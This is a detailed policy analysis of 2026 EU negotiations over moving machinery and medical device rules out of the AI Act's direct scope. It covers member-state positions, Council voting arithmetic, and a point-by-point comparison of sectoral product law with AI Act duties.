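The other four states named as contributors are Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania. They would bring the total to exactly ten, but their names come from a single second-hand summary, and neither Council papers nor independent reporting confirm them. If Hungary was one of the ten, at least one of these four was not. Agence Europe's list of seven does not settle who the ten were, because the word "including" suggests it is incomplete, and because it covers opponents of the amendment in May, not contributors to the April document. Hungary may have decided its position later, or Politico may have read its comments as neutral.

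The February comments help a little. The Presidency's draft at that point did not include the transfer, so governments were mostly writing about other parts of the Omnibus, but their comments still give an idea of how much change to the AI Act each would accept:

- Austria was the strictest. It wanted the high-risk requirements to apply on the original dates, with a delay only for fines, so that authorities could start by giving companies guidance.
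- Denmark welcomed the later deadlines and the Presidency's "focus on simplification". But it thought that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main purpose of the Omnibus, and it wanted the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI at least six months before the rules applied.
- The Netherlands welcomed stricter limits on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems, and asked for a fuller justification of the cases in which companies could use such data.
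- Slovakia could live with moving the general duty to promote "AI literacy", or basic knowledge of AI among staff, from companies to governments. It stressed that providers and users of high-risk systems would still have to train their people.
- Slovenia disagreed with that change and wanted the duty to remain binding on companies for all AI systems.
- Spain's main demand was a ban on AI that makes fake intimate images of real people, which it called a red line. On the overlap with sectoral law it sided with Germany, up to a point.

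Apart from Spain, these governments look like natural opponents of the transfer. Denmark wanted little beyond a delay, and Austria wanted even less. Slovakia is harder to classify, because its remarks on AI literacy don't suggest strong views about machinery or medical devices.

Among the less certain names, Portugal worried in February that leaving AI literacy to national governments would produce "divergent literacy standards". It might well also dislike splitting the AI rules between twelve product laws, but this is weak evidence. Greece and Latvia contributed to the February round, while Romania did not. Hungary accepted the new deadlines and asked for more time to set up its regulatory sandbox, so its later opposition to the transfer was not part of a general resistance to loosening the Act.

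Finland supported the Commission's separate proposal to move medical devices to Section B but was undecided on the rest of Section A. In its view, moving the rest could reduce administrative work, but would also shift away from one set of rules for all sectors and "therefore requires discussion".

### The February appeal for industrial AI

In February, Spain had signed an appeal with Germany, France, Italy and Poland that seemed to take the opposite position. Digital Watch presented it as renewed pressure to scale back the rules for industrial AI, and counted ten signatories, who are not the ten states in the Politico report. The published version, Friends of Industry's *Joint statement on strengthening the competitiveness of European industry*, has 13 signatories, perhaps because some joined late. Besides those five countries, they are Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal,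 Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia.

Spain was not the only state that signed the appeal and also opposed the transfer. Four of the six known opponents signed the appeal, and Denmark and the Netherlands did not. If Portugal and Romania were also among the ten, six of the ten had signed.

The statement's wording mostly resolves the contradiction. It has only a few lines on AI, among longer passages on simplifying EU legislation and on carbon pricing. The signatories ask for realistic deadlines, clear guidance and standards, and "a clarification of the interplay between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation". They do not ask for an exemption for machinery or mention Section B. Clarification could take the form of better guidelines, a joint inspection or an equivalence clause, and Germany and Spain could both sign because the word did not commit them to any of these.

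Parts of the statement even fit the opponents' view better. The ministers want legislators to remove overlaps and contradictions between laws, but they also write that "Horizontal issues" (those common to many sectors) "should be addressed via a central legislative act". Their example is public procurement, and they may not have been thinking of AI. Applied to AI, however, this principle supports keeping one AI Act rather than spreading its requirements across a dozen sectoral laws.

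Ministers of industry, whose job is to listen to manufacturers, signed the statement. In Spain, López's digital ministry spoke for the government on the AI Act at the April meeting in Cyprus. Ministries in the same government often have different priorities, and an industry minister may sign a general statement on competitiveness without settling the government's position on Annex I.

Spain's own comments to the Council are better evidence of what it wanted in February. It wrote that it supported Germany's request for an equivalence clause, but it proposed a different one. Under Germany's clause, a company that followed specific provisions of sectoral law would meet the AI Act's requirements if those provisions addressed them "with the same objective". Spain would have allowed this only if the sectoral law contained the requirements "at least at the same level of detail". Spain also left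 out monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which Germany's clause covered.

Germany's clause could have given the maker of the press with the hand-detecting camera considerable relief. Machinery law requires the maker to assess and reduce hazards, which is broadly what the AI Act's risk management rules aim to do. Under Spain's clause, the maker would have had to show that machinery law covered the same points in the same detail. The AI Act would still have applied wherever machinery law did not do so, as with the images used to train the camera. Spain supported Germany's aim of avoiding duplicate work, but its condition would have removed much of the relief.

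Spain had a similar reservation about cybersecurity. It accepted Germany's idea that compliance with another EU law could count under the AI Act, but only if that law was equally detailed and dealt specifically with AI systems rather than traditional software. On a smaller point, it fully backed Germany's preference for single procedures to authorise inspection bodies.

Spain's position therefore changed less between February and April than its choice of allies suggests. In February it offered Germany a narrow equivalence clause, and in the non-paper, with Denmark and Slovenia, it rejected a broad one and any "automatic equivalence presumptions". The April position is a little stricter. Spain may have hardened its view after Parliament voted for the transfer, or accepted stricter wording to win over the other two signatories. But it had never supported letting less demanding sectoral law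 replace the AI Act.

### Could the opponents have blocked the transfer?

The opponents could block the transfer in the Council with four or more states representing over 35% of the EU's population. Any 13 of the 27 states could also block it by not voting in favour, because it needed 15 votes to pass. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The following shares are calculated from Eurostat's population figures for 1 January 2025, when the EU had about 450 million inhabitants:

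| Group | States | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six certain opponents | 6 | 20% | No |
| The six and Hungary | 7 | 22% | No |
| The six, Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania | 10 | 29% | No |
| Those ten and Hungary | 11 | 31% | No |
| Those ten and Poland | 11 | 37% | Yes |
| The six, Hungary and France | 8 | 37% | Yes |

Even if all four doubtful names are right, the ten states were about six percentage points short of being able to block the transfer by themselves. Spain has more than half the population of the six certain opponents, and the other five together have only 9% of the EU's population. Spain's position therefore mattered a lot, and Germany would have gained much by winning it over with an equivalence clause.

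The ten could have made up the difference in two ways. One was to win over any of the four largest states they lacked (Germany, France, Italy and Poland), but MLex had reported that Germany and Italy backed Parliament, which left France and Poland. The other was to recruit any three further states, however small, which would have brought the number of opponents to 13. With Hungary on their side, for example, they would have needed only Luxembourg and Malta, which together have about 0.3% of the EU's population.

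The task was harder for the six alone. Adding France would have brought them to just over 35%, so close to the threshold that a slight difference in the official population figures could have left them short. Adding Poland instead would have brought them to 28%.

It is unclear whether France or Poland would have joined. Both had signed the industry ministers' appeal, but that is weak evidence for the reasons above. In its February comments, France wanted less paperwork for providers who conclude that their systems are not high-risk, but it also wanted AI systems to meet the EU's general cybersecurity law in addition to the AI Act. Poland opposed giving companies extra time to label AI-generated content. These comments do not show how either government would have voted on machinery.

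The opponents probably did not need a formal blocking minority. Ambassadors seldom vote on a negotiating mandate. Instead, the Presidency listens to the delegations and judges what a qualified majority would accept, so a text that ten states openly dislike is already at risk if several others are unenthusiastic. Bertuzzi reported that governments "largely" opposed moving the AI rules into sectoral law, which suggests that resistance went beyond the ten. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI.

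The supporters of the transfer had a harder task. Germany and Italy together have about 32% of the EU's population, but they needed 13 more states with another 33% to get the transfer through the Council. Blocking a final deal that left it out would have been easier, because they needed only two more states with a little over 3% of the population combined, such as the Czech Republic and Finland.

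## Would machinery have lost protections?

The charge of deregulation is correct only if the transfer would have removed rules that sectoral law did not replace. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain tried to prove this for machinery, the sector that Germany most wanted to move. They were right that some duties would have disappeared, especially those that apply once a machine is in use. But their comparison contains several errors, and machinery law has more rules on AI than they acknowledged.

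### Two kinds of supervision

Denmark, Slovenia and Spain argue that lawmakers cannot simply move a law between Section A and Section B, because the two sections have different systems for checking products. They say independent bodies certify Section A products against harmonised standards, and the company selling the product keeps full legal responsibility. In Section B sectors such as civil aviation, public authorities typically give the approval.

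They do not explain why this difference would matter for safety, but one plausible reason is that a delay in writing AI rules is riskier for machinery than for aircraft. An aviation authority can usually question a manufacturer about an unfamiliar technology and withhold approval until it is satisfied, even if the detailed rules do not yet mention that technology. A body that inspects presses has less freedom, because its job is to check the press against the requirements in machinery law. If those requirements do not cover training data, the inspector has little basis for asking about it.

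The division between the two Sections is less tidy than the non-paper suggests. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that Section B already contains a law of the Section A type, the directive on ships' equipment, but in the same answer it listed ships' equipment among the sectors whose laws are not of this type. Section A is mixed too. Under Article 25 of the machinery law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), only makers of certain riskier products need an outside body to check them, and other makers check their own machines.

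Lawmakers could have written AI requirements into machinery law and left the existing inspection bodies to check them. The argument about supervision is a good objection to moving machinery out of the AI Act before machinery law has AI rules, but a much weaker one if those rules are added at the same time.

### Which duties would have lapsed?

The three governments say Section B does not carry over these duties: quality management, the duties of importers and authorised representatives, registration in an EU database, transparency, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. For AI in machines, they were right about quality management, incident reporting and monitoring, but their claims about the other duties are weaker.

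Registration should not be on the list. Article 49 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 49 Registration*, requires it only for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment software. Article 71, reproduced in the firm's *Article 71 EU Database for High-Risk AI Systems Listed in Annex III*, limits the database to the same uses. The maker of the press with the hand-detecting camera never had to register the camera, so the transfer could not have removed a duty to do so.

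The non-paper wrongly cites Article 18 for the duties of importers and authorised representatives. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires the provider to keep the technical file and other compliance documents for ten years. The duties of authorised representatives are in Article 22, and those of importers are in Article 23.

The wrong number matters because machinery law has close counterparts to these duties. Manufacturers must keep their documentation for at least ten years. Importers must make sure the manufacturer has carried out the right assessment, and must tell the authorities immediately if they believe a machine is dangerous. One difference is that the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative, while machinery law makes this optional.

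"Transparency" probably refers to Article 13, on instructions for customers, which Parliament's text would have carried into machinery law.

The list oddly leaves out data governance, human oversight and accuracy, which look like larger losses. This is probably because Section B makes some provision for them. When the Commission writes AI rules for a Section B sector, it must take into account Articles 8 to 15, which include these requirements, but it does not have to do the same for quality management, monitoring or incident reporting. Lawmakers kept to this pattern in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended seven more articles of aviation law to add the same obligation, each time referring only to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

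Under the usual Section B model, the Commission could therefore have finished its work on machinery without ever adding these three duties.

### The comparison with machinery law

The annex to the non-paper compares Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, with machinery law under nine headings. Its entries for the AI Act are broadly accurate. Those for machinery law are more uneven:

| Subject | The non-paper's entry for machinery law | What machinery law requires | Assessment |
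|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the quality system | Mandatory for series production and for one inspection route | Procedures to keep series production compliant; a full quality system only on that one route | Overstates machinery law |
| Regulatory compliance | Implicit in series production | The maker must take account of changes in design and standards | Right, but largely a difference of form |
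| Risk management | A general principle, outside the quality system | A binding risk assessment and an order of priority for reducing hazards | Incomplete |
| Data governance | Not specified | No quality rules for training data | Right |
| Monitoring after sale | A register of complaints | Also sample tests of machines already on the market, where the risks justify them | Incomplete |
| Incident notification | Immediate corrective action | Also immediate notice to the authorities if a machine presents a risk | Incomplete |
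| Development | Refers to manufacturing | The full quality system also covers design | Wrong |
| Management responsibility | Structure, responsibilities and powers of management | The same, but only on the full quality route | Right, but shows little difference |
| Company size | Inspection bodies take it into account | The same, including when they set fees | Right, but not a lost protection |

The entry on data governance matters most. Machinery law has no rule on how a manufacturer selects, labels or checks training images. It does require that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, so a press camera that cannot recognise dark gloves would break machinery law as well as the AI Act. If safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the data and the testing behind the system. But machinery law sets no standard for what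 the data should contain, so an inspector who found only pale, bare hands in the training set could not cite a specific rule against it.

The three governments weakened their own case in the entry on scope. Machinery law requires procedures that keep a production run consistent with the approved design, which is much less than a quality management system. A full system is mandatory only for manufacturers who choose the full quality assurance route. The press maker can instead have an outside body examine a specimen of the press and then control its own production, or have the body check each press individually. On either of these two routes, removing Article 17 would have left the maker with no general duty to run a full quality system.

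On development, the non-paper makes the opposite mistake by understating what full quality assurance covers. It cites the part that deals with manufacturing and contrasts it with the AI Act's rules on development. In EU product law, full quality assurance also covers design, including how the manufacturer controls and verifies it. Article 17 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System*, uses very similar language about "design, design control and design verification". The two laws therefore have a good deal in common for a manufacturer using full quality assurance, as Germany had argued.

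Risk management is binding under machinery law, although the term "general principle" makes it sound optional. The maker has to eliminate hazards where possible, protect people against those that remain, and warn users about any remaining risk. The maker also has to consider foreseeable misuse and the machine's whole lifetime. For machines that learn, the risk assessment must cover their behaviour after sale, as the agricultural machinery association CEMA explained in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*. The AI Act goes further in one important respect by requiring the provider to keep updating the assessment with monitoring data.

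Machinery would have lost most of that monitoring. Under machinery law, manufacturers only have to test samples of machines on the market "when deemed appropriate" and keep a register of complaints "if necessary". A press maker could reasonably decide that a few complaints about false stops require neither. But Article 72 of the AI Act requires the maker to plan how it will collect evidence on the camera's performance, and then to collect it for as long as the system is in use.

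Machinery law and the AI Act differ less on incident reporting than the non-paper implies. Suppose the camera misses a hand and the operator loses two fingers. Machinery law requires the maker to inform the authorities immediately if the press presents a risk, and an amputation is good evidence that it does. But the maker might conclude that the press complies with the law and that the miss fell within the error rate stated in its instructions. Article 73 of the AI Act leaves less room for that judgement, because the maker must report a serious injury once it has established a link between the injury and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. However, machinery law can require a report before anyone is hurt, if the maker discovers the fault.

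The entry on company size does not show a loss of protection. Article 17 of the AI Act lets small companies run a simpler quality system, and machinery law has no matching concession. This is a fair point about burdens, but a company that no longer has to run the system does not need a simpler version of it.

In their main text, the three governments also promise a comparison covering human oversight and protection against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. The annex has no row for either. Machinery law has relevant rules on both, so including them would have made the gap look narrower.

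### What machinery law requires of software that learns

The three governments write that sectoral laws, including those on machinery, predate AI as a regulatory category. This is wrong for the new machinery regulation, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the AI Act, in April 2021. The Commission intended the AI Act to cover the AI system and the machinery regulation to cover its safe integration into the machine. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. It replaces a 2006 directive that had no provisions on machine learning.

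Several of the new rules apply to safety-related software whether or not it uses AI:

- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it.
- The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software.
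- The maker's risk assessment sets the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A log must trace interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.
- National authorities can ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance.

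Further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. The interface must suit the operators, and where relevant the machine must clearly communicate to them what it is about to do and why.

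The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists self-evolving safety components as one of six product categories that require an outside check.

In places, machinery law matches or exceeds the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to keep records of safety decisions for a year, twice the AI Act's six-month minimum for providers' logs. But manufacturers keep the machinery records only to prove compliance if an authority asks, while the AI Act's logs also help the maker and the factory monitor the system.

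The machinery rule on attacks is broad enough to cover a patterned glove designed to hide a hand from the camera. Article 15 of the AI Act leaves less to interpretation because it explicitly mentions such inputs, along with the manipulation of training data. On human oversight, machinery law requires stop controls and, with some exceptions, an emergency stop. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it does not address the danger that operators come to trust the camera too much.

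The July amending law reflects both sides of the argument about duplication. In one recital, lawmakers wrote that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". In another, they accepted that applying the Act alongside machinery law "might lead to overlaps". Both statements are defensible, since the two laws overlap on cybersecurity, logging and control of the machine, but not on training data or systematic monitoring.

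The word "self-evolving" may create another gap. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) argues that the special rules miss the AI that matters most in practice, models that stop learning before sale. If so, a camera with a fixed model would have to meet the general software rules but not the rules on recording its decisions or correcting it.

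This argument partly undermines itself. The AI Act treats an AI system in a machine as high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside check. For many machines, the only ground for a check would be that their safety software is self-evolving. If that term excludes fixed models, many of them are not high-risk either, and would have lost nothing in the transfer.

The press camera might be an exception. Machinery law has a second list of riskier products, which includes hand-fed metal presses and devices that detect people. Makers of these products can avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. Because the AI Act sets conditions on that option, AI in such products can probably be high-risk even if the model never changes after sale. For these machines, the gap TÜV AI.Lab identified would have meant a loss of protections.

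### Eleven laws out of twelve

Machinery law was also the best case for the transfer, if TÜV AI.Lab's count is right. TÜV AI.Lab examined what requirements for AI each sectoral law in Section A contains and how far these deal with risks specific to AI. Machinery law was the only one of the twelve, counting the old and new toy laws as one, that had AI-specific requirements.

Three of the eleven laws address software. The two on medical products set general requirements for it, and the directive on radio equipment covers it to the extent that it affects how the radio works. TÜV AI.Lab found no mention of software in the other eight, which include the laws on lifts, pressure equipment and cableways.

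The new toy regulation shows why, because its recitals state that toys with AI systems must comply with the AI Act, while its articles set no AI requirements of their own. (TÜV AI.Lab's entry records "no mention" of AI in the regulation, which can only refer to the articles.) Lawmakers left this gap on purpose because they expected the AI Act to fill it. This helps the opponents' case more than the count alone does, since an exemption from the AI Act would have removed requirements that the toy regulation relied on.

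However, a search for AI-specific rules misses the general safety duties that also cover AI. A lift must not move with its doors open, whether a neural network or a simple relay controls them. TÜV AI.Lab itself explains that general product safety rules would still apply, so it overstates its result when it concludes that AI in these sectors would be "gar nicht reguliert" (not regulated at all). These laws do lack rules on how to build and test an AI system so that it meets the general duties.

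Five testing companies, including TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, set up TÜV AI.Lab in 2023. It develops criteria and methods for testing AI systems, and it shares the testing companies' financial interest in the AI Act's inspections. But the count is easy to check against the published laws, and DIGITALEUROPE, which has opposing interests, did not dispute it.

### Was it a "sector exit"?

Opponents of the transfer called it a "sector exit", and the phrase spread well beyond the testing industry. DIGITALEUROPE said the German unions had made this criticism, as had 32 organisations that signed an open letter on 7 April, including the European consumer organisation BEUC. DIGITALEUROPE believed that TÜV AI.Lab had supplied the evidence for all of them.

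DIGITALEUROPE replied that the eleven-out-of-twelve finding describes the law before the transfer. Afterwards, it said, the AI requirements would apply to each product through its sectoral law, so no product would leave the AI Act's scope. TÜV AI.Lab had assumed the opposite. It described Parliament's provisions on sectoral rules as purely programmatic, obliging no one to act.

DIGITALEUROPE was more accurate on this point. TÜV AI.Lab was writing before the plenary vote, about the committees' text. The text Parliament adopted imported the requirements for the AI system into machinery law without the Commission having to act first.

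But DIGITALEUROPE also claimed that "all high-risk obligations remain", and not all of them would have. It listed transparency, data governance, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, all from Articles 10 to 15. It left out quality management, monitoring and incident reporting, the three duties that the non-paper was right about.

The two sides also disagreed about delay. TÜV AI.Lab predicted that the EU would finish amending the sectoral laws in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and that the new rules would bind companies from the early to mid-2030s. It called this a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years, even in the best case. That figure is too high even on TÜV AI.Lab's own dates, because it includes years in which the AI Act would not have applied to presses anyway. Both Parliament and the Council wanted to postpone the Act's duties for products until August 2028, so the gap would have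 been about two to seven years.

DIGITALEUROPE objected that the timeline assumed new legislation for every sector. Parliament's text would have let the Commission adapt the sectoral rules through delegated acts, a faster procedure in which the Commission amends technical parts of a law and Parliament and the Council can object. This criticism is fair, but DIGITALEUROPE also called any extra delay "negligible" without evidence. It pointed to cars and aircraft, where nobody complained that AI rules were inconsistent. But the articles requiring the Commission to take the AI Act into account in those sectors did not yet apply in April 2026, so the Section B model had no track record.

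A bare transfer would therefore have left everything to later rules, whereas Parliament's text left them mainly the duties on quality management, monitoring and incidents.

The final compromise suggests the opponents were right about those missing duties. The July law moved machinery to Section B but requires the Commission to add rules to machinery law that reflect Articles 17, 72 and 73, as well as Article 19 on keeping logs. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028. If machinery law had already covered these subjects adequately, negotiators would probably not have named them. EUROGIP cautioned in August that the effect would depend on what the Commission writes.

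The non-paper left out a loss that mattered to the unions. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before a high-risk AI system comes into use, and Parliament's text would have ended that duty for the press camera. Machinery law binds the companies that make, import and sell machines, and largely leaves the protection of workers who use them to other laws. EU workplace law requires employers to inform and train workers about their equipment, but it has no direct equivalent of the AI Act duty. The July law does not direct the Commission to replace that duty.

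## Were medical devices a different case?

The ten states' position was hardest to defend for medical devices. Four months before Politico's report, the Commission had proposed a separate bill that would move these products to Section B. Medical device law also requires a full quality system and close monitoring after sale, which machinery law mostly does not. But medical device law has few rules on how manufacturers train AI systems, and the Commission's bill did not require anyone to write more.

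### What medical device law requires

The Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, covers everything from sticking plasters to pacemakers, including software with a medical purpose. It has applied since May 2021. The in vitro diagnostics regulation, (EU) 2017/746, covers tests on samples from the body, such as HIV tests, and has applied since May 2022.

Both laws sort products into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III for devices, and A to D for tests. Manufacturers can approve most class I devices themselves. From class IIa upwards, an inspection body (a "notified body" in EU law) has to audit the manufacturer's quality system and examine its technical files. In the two middle classes, it generally examines the files for only a sample of products.

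The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence that the device is safe, performs as intended and does patients more good than harm. Makers of metalworking presses don't have to provide comparable evidence. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting data on it and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, write regular safety reports. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, and sooner if a patient dies.

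### An AI that flags suspected tumours

Some AI software marks suspected lung tumours on CT scans for a radiologist to review. Because it informs a diagnosis, it is in class IIa or higher under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, as reproduced by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. The rule requires a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A missed tumour can cause either, so the software is probably in class IIb or III. An inspection body has to check it in any of these classes, which makes it a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

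The best official comparison of the two sets of rules is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a question-and-answer document that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board issued jointly. It is not legally binding, but every member state has representatives on both bodies, so it is better evidence than a paper from either side's lobbyists. Its starting point is that medical device law addresses the risks of software but does not "explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

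For the tumour detector, the AI Act as it stood in April 2026 compares with medical device law as follows:

| Duty | Medical device law | What the AI Act adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | An inspection body audits the manufacturer | The same body checks the AI requirements in the same procedure | Duplicated, but combined |
| Proof that it works | Clinical evaluation for the intended patients | Tests against accuracy measures set in advance | Mostly duplicated |
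| Monitoring after sale | A surveillance system and safety reports | Where relevant, checks on how the detector interacts with other AI | Mostly duplicated |
| Quality system | Mandatory for the whole device | Procedures for data and logs | Partly covered |
| Risk management | Continuous, for health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights | Partly covered |
| Technical file | Software design and testing | Training data and design choices, in the same file | Partly covered |
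| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Protection against tampering with the model or its training data | Partly covered |
| Instructions | Purpose, limits and risks | Enough information to interpret the output | Partly covered |
| Bias | Clinical data must represent the intended patients | A search for bias in the data, and measures to correct it | Partly covered |
| Human oversight | A design that reduces user error | A person can understand, overrule and stop the system | Partly covered |
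| Training data | No explicit quality standard | Data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Mostly new |
| Logs | Tracing of the device itself | An automatic record of what the system does | New |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents affecting health | Only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | New, but narrow |
| Hospital's duties | Mostly a matter for national law | Follow the instructions, assign oversight, monitor the system | New |

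The AI Act's requirements for training data are only "mostly" new because the Medical Device Coordination Group reads medical device law as already requiring data that represent the intended patients. No rule in that law mentions training data, so a manufacturer could dispute this reading.

If most of the training scans were of heavy smokers over 60, taken on one make of scanner, the detector might miss tumours in younger women who never smoked. A good clinical evaluation would reveal this, and in one respect it protects patients better than a rule on data, because it measures whether the detector finds tumours. But it only reveals failures in groups the manufacturer tested in sufficient numbers. A manufacturer required to examine the training data can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

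Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. If a hospital learns that the detector performed badly for three months after a scanner upgrade, it needs to know which patients to call back. Medical device law makes the product traceable through the supply chain, but tracing it does not show what the software did with a particular scan.

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is a useful addition for the tumour detector, since a radiologist who has seen it perform well for a year may stop looking closely at the scans it leaves unmarked. The rule needs careful handling in other devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group warns that software in a highly autonomous surgical system should not let a person intervene in critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. This supports the industry's view that general AI rules need a medical interpretation, but the group gave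 one without moving anything to Section B.

The AI Act itself also removes one overlap with medical device law. Article 73(10) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report an incident under the Act only if it involves a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They report ordinary safety incidents only under the medical device rules.

Medical device law therefore already covers most of the quality management, monitoring and incident reporting requirements that machinery would have lost. Its main gaps concern training data and logs, which Articles 10 and 12 of the AI Act cover. Parliament's text would have added both articles to medical device law. Apart from the hospital's duties, the tumour detector would have lost fairly little under that text, but it would have lost more under the Commission's version.

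### The Commission's December 2025 proposal

The Commission presented its revision of the two medical laws on 16 December 2025, four weeks after the AI omnibus. Nine member states, including Germany and Slovenia, had asked for reform a year earlier, but they could want simpler device rules without wanting the laws moved to Section B.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) mostly concerns matters other than AI. The Commission had found that the two medical device laws made devices safer, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost, and that some innovative and niche devices were becoming harder to obtain. The change to the AI Act takes up half a page near the end, where Article 4 moves both laws from Section A to Section B.

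A recital justifies the move to Section B by saying that applying the AI Act and medical device law in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation", but it names no overlapping requirement. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate "in terms of timing and efficiency". It estimated that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year, but this figure does not show how much the move to Section B would save. Its call for evidence drew 427 submissions, including 199 from companies and one from a consumer organisation. The Commission reported support for greater consistency with the EU's AI legislation, which is a vaguer aim than the change it proposed.

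The bill follows the usual Section B model for replacing the AI Act's direct duties. The Commission could amend the safety requirements in medical device law to cover AI, taking Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into account, but it would not have to, and the bill sets no deadline. The bill also has no clause like the one in Parliament's text that would have carried those articles over directly.

Lawyers who advise manufacturers read it similarly. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes the change as "effectively exempting" these products from most of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the proposal does not expressly prescribe AI-specific documents such as robustness test results, so their content would depend on what the Commission adopted later.

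If the Commission wrote rules specifically for medical devices, they could be better than the AI Act's. *MDR moves to Section B of the AI Act*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, suggests that the Commission could turn the general rule on human oversight into a requirement that a diagnostic device always display a confidence score. For the tumour detector, that would be more useful than an instruction to make oversight possible. The Commission could also write a data rule specifically for medical training sets.

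The bill's timing is also odd. The move to Section B would take effect the day the new law entered into force, but the power to amend the safety requirements, and the duty to consider the AI Act when doing so, would start six months later. In practice this would matter only if the law entered into force after, or shortly before, the AI Act's duties for products begin in August 2028.

### Looser medical rules in the same bill

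The case for moving medical devices relies on the strictness of medical device law, but the Commission's bill would also relax that law. Among other things, it would:

- remove the five-year limit on certificates, and replace recertification with periodic reviews
- reduce the number of technical files that inspection bodies examine for medium-risk devices
- allow surveillance audits every two years where no safety issues have arisen
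- require less frequent updates of safety reports
- give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report less severe incidents

Some of these changes may be sensible, and the Commission's evaluation gives reasons for them. An inspector who rereads the same file may learn nothing new. But an AI system can perform worse without any change to its software, for example when a hospital buys new scanners. Regular checks therefore matter more for the tumour detector than for a wheelchair.

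The bill would also put some software into a lower risk class. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official, Alkhayat, said the aim was to align classes more closely with clinical risk and avoid classifying software too highly. COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging companies, was not fully satisfied. It objected in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key terms in the new rule were too open to interpretation.

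Software that drops to class I and no longer needs an outside check leaves the AI Act's high-risk category, whichever section of Annex I the medical laws are in. The tumour detector is unlikely to drop that far, but software for milder conditions might.

AI that hospitals build for their own use already falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because no inspection body has to check it. The bill would let them share these devices with other hospitals when this serves patients or public health. A university hospital could then share a tumour detector it built for itself with several others, without the high-risk duties applying. Keeping medical devices in Section A would not have prevented this.

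### Two bills and a divided Commission

In February, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to include the medical bill's proposed move of medical devices in the AI omnibus, which it said would give manufacturers "early legal certainty". It also asked them to treat other products in the same way. Parliament did both in March.

If the transfer was deregulation, the Commission had proposed deregulation first. In that case, the ten states needed to explain why they trusted the AI Act's direct rules more than the Commission did, even though the Commission had drafted them. DIGITALEUROPE used this argument effectively in April.

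The Commission was divided, however. DIGITALEUROPE reported that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, considered the existing provisions sufficient to make the AI Act and sectoral laws work together. This is an opponent's summary of the office's view, but an opponent had little reason to invent it. The Commission's bill for medical devices was part of a health package and was meant mainly to relieve a sector in trouble.

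The precedent also does not apply as widely as the industry wanted. Medical devices are subject to clinical evaluation, a mandatory quality system and surveillance after sale, while toys and lifts face nothing as demanding. A government could accept the move for devices and reject it for other products without contradicting itself, and Finland had come close to this position in February. The ten states had a harder case to make because, according to Politico, they opposed both. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain made their detailed comparison only for machinery, so it gives little support to the case against moving medical devices.

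### The industry's case and the replies

Manufacturers argued that duplication was worse for medical devices than elsewhere because medical law already covered so much. They also objected that the two laws treat risk differently. According to DIGITALEUROPE, manufacturers cannot comply with both, because the AI Act requires them to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, whereas medical law accepts a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it.

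If the maker of the tumour detector sets it to flag more suspicious spots, it will find more cancers, but more healthy people will have biopsies. Under medical law, the benefit must outweigh that harm. DIGITALEUROPE's worry is understandable, because the AI Act's rules on risk management do not mention clinical benefit, but it exaggerates the conflict. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", not zero, and medical law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. An inspector could apply both tests to the detector and reach the same answer.

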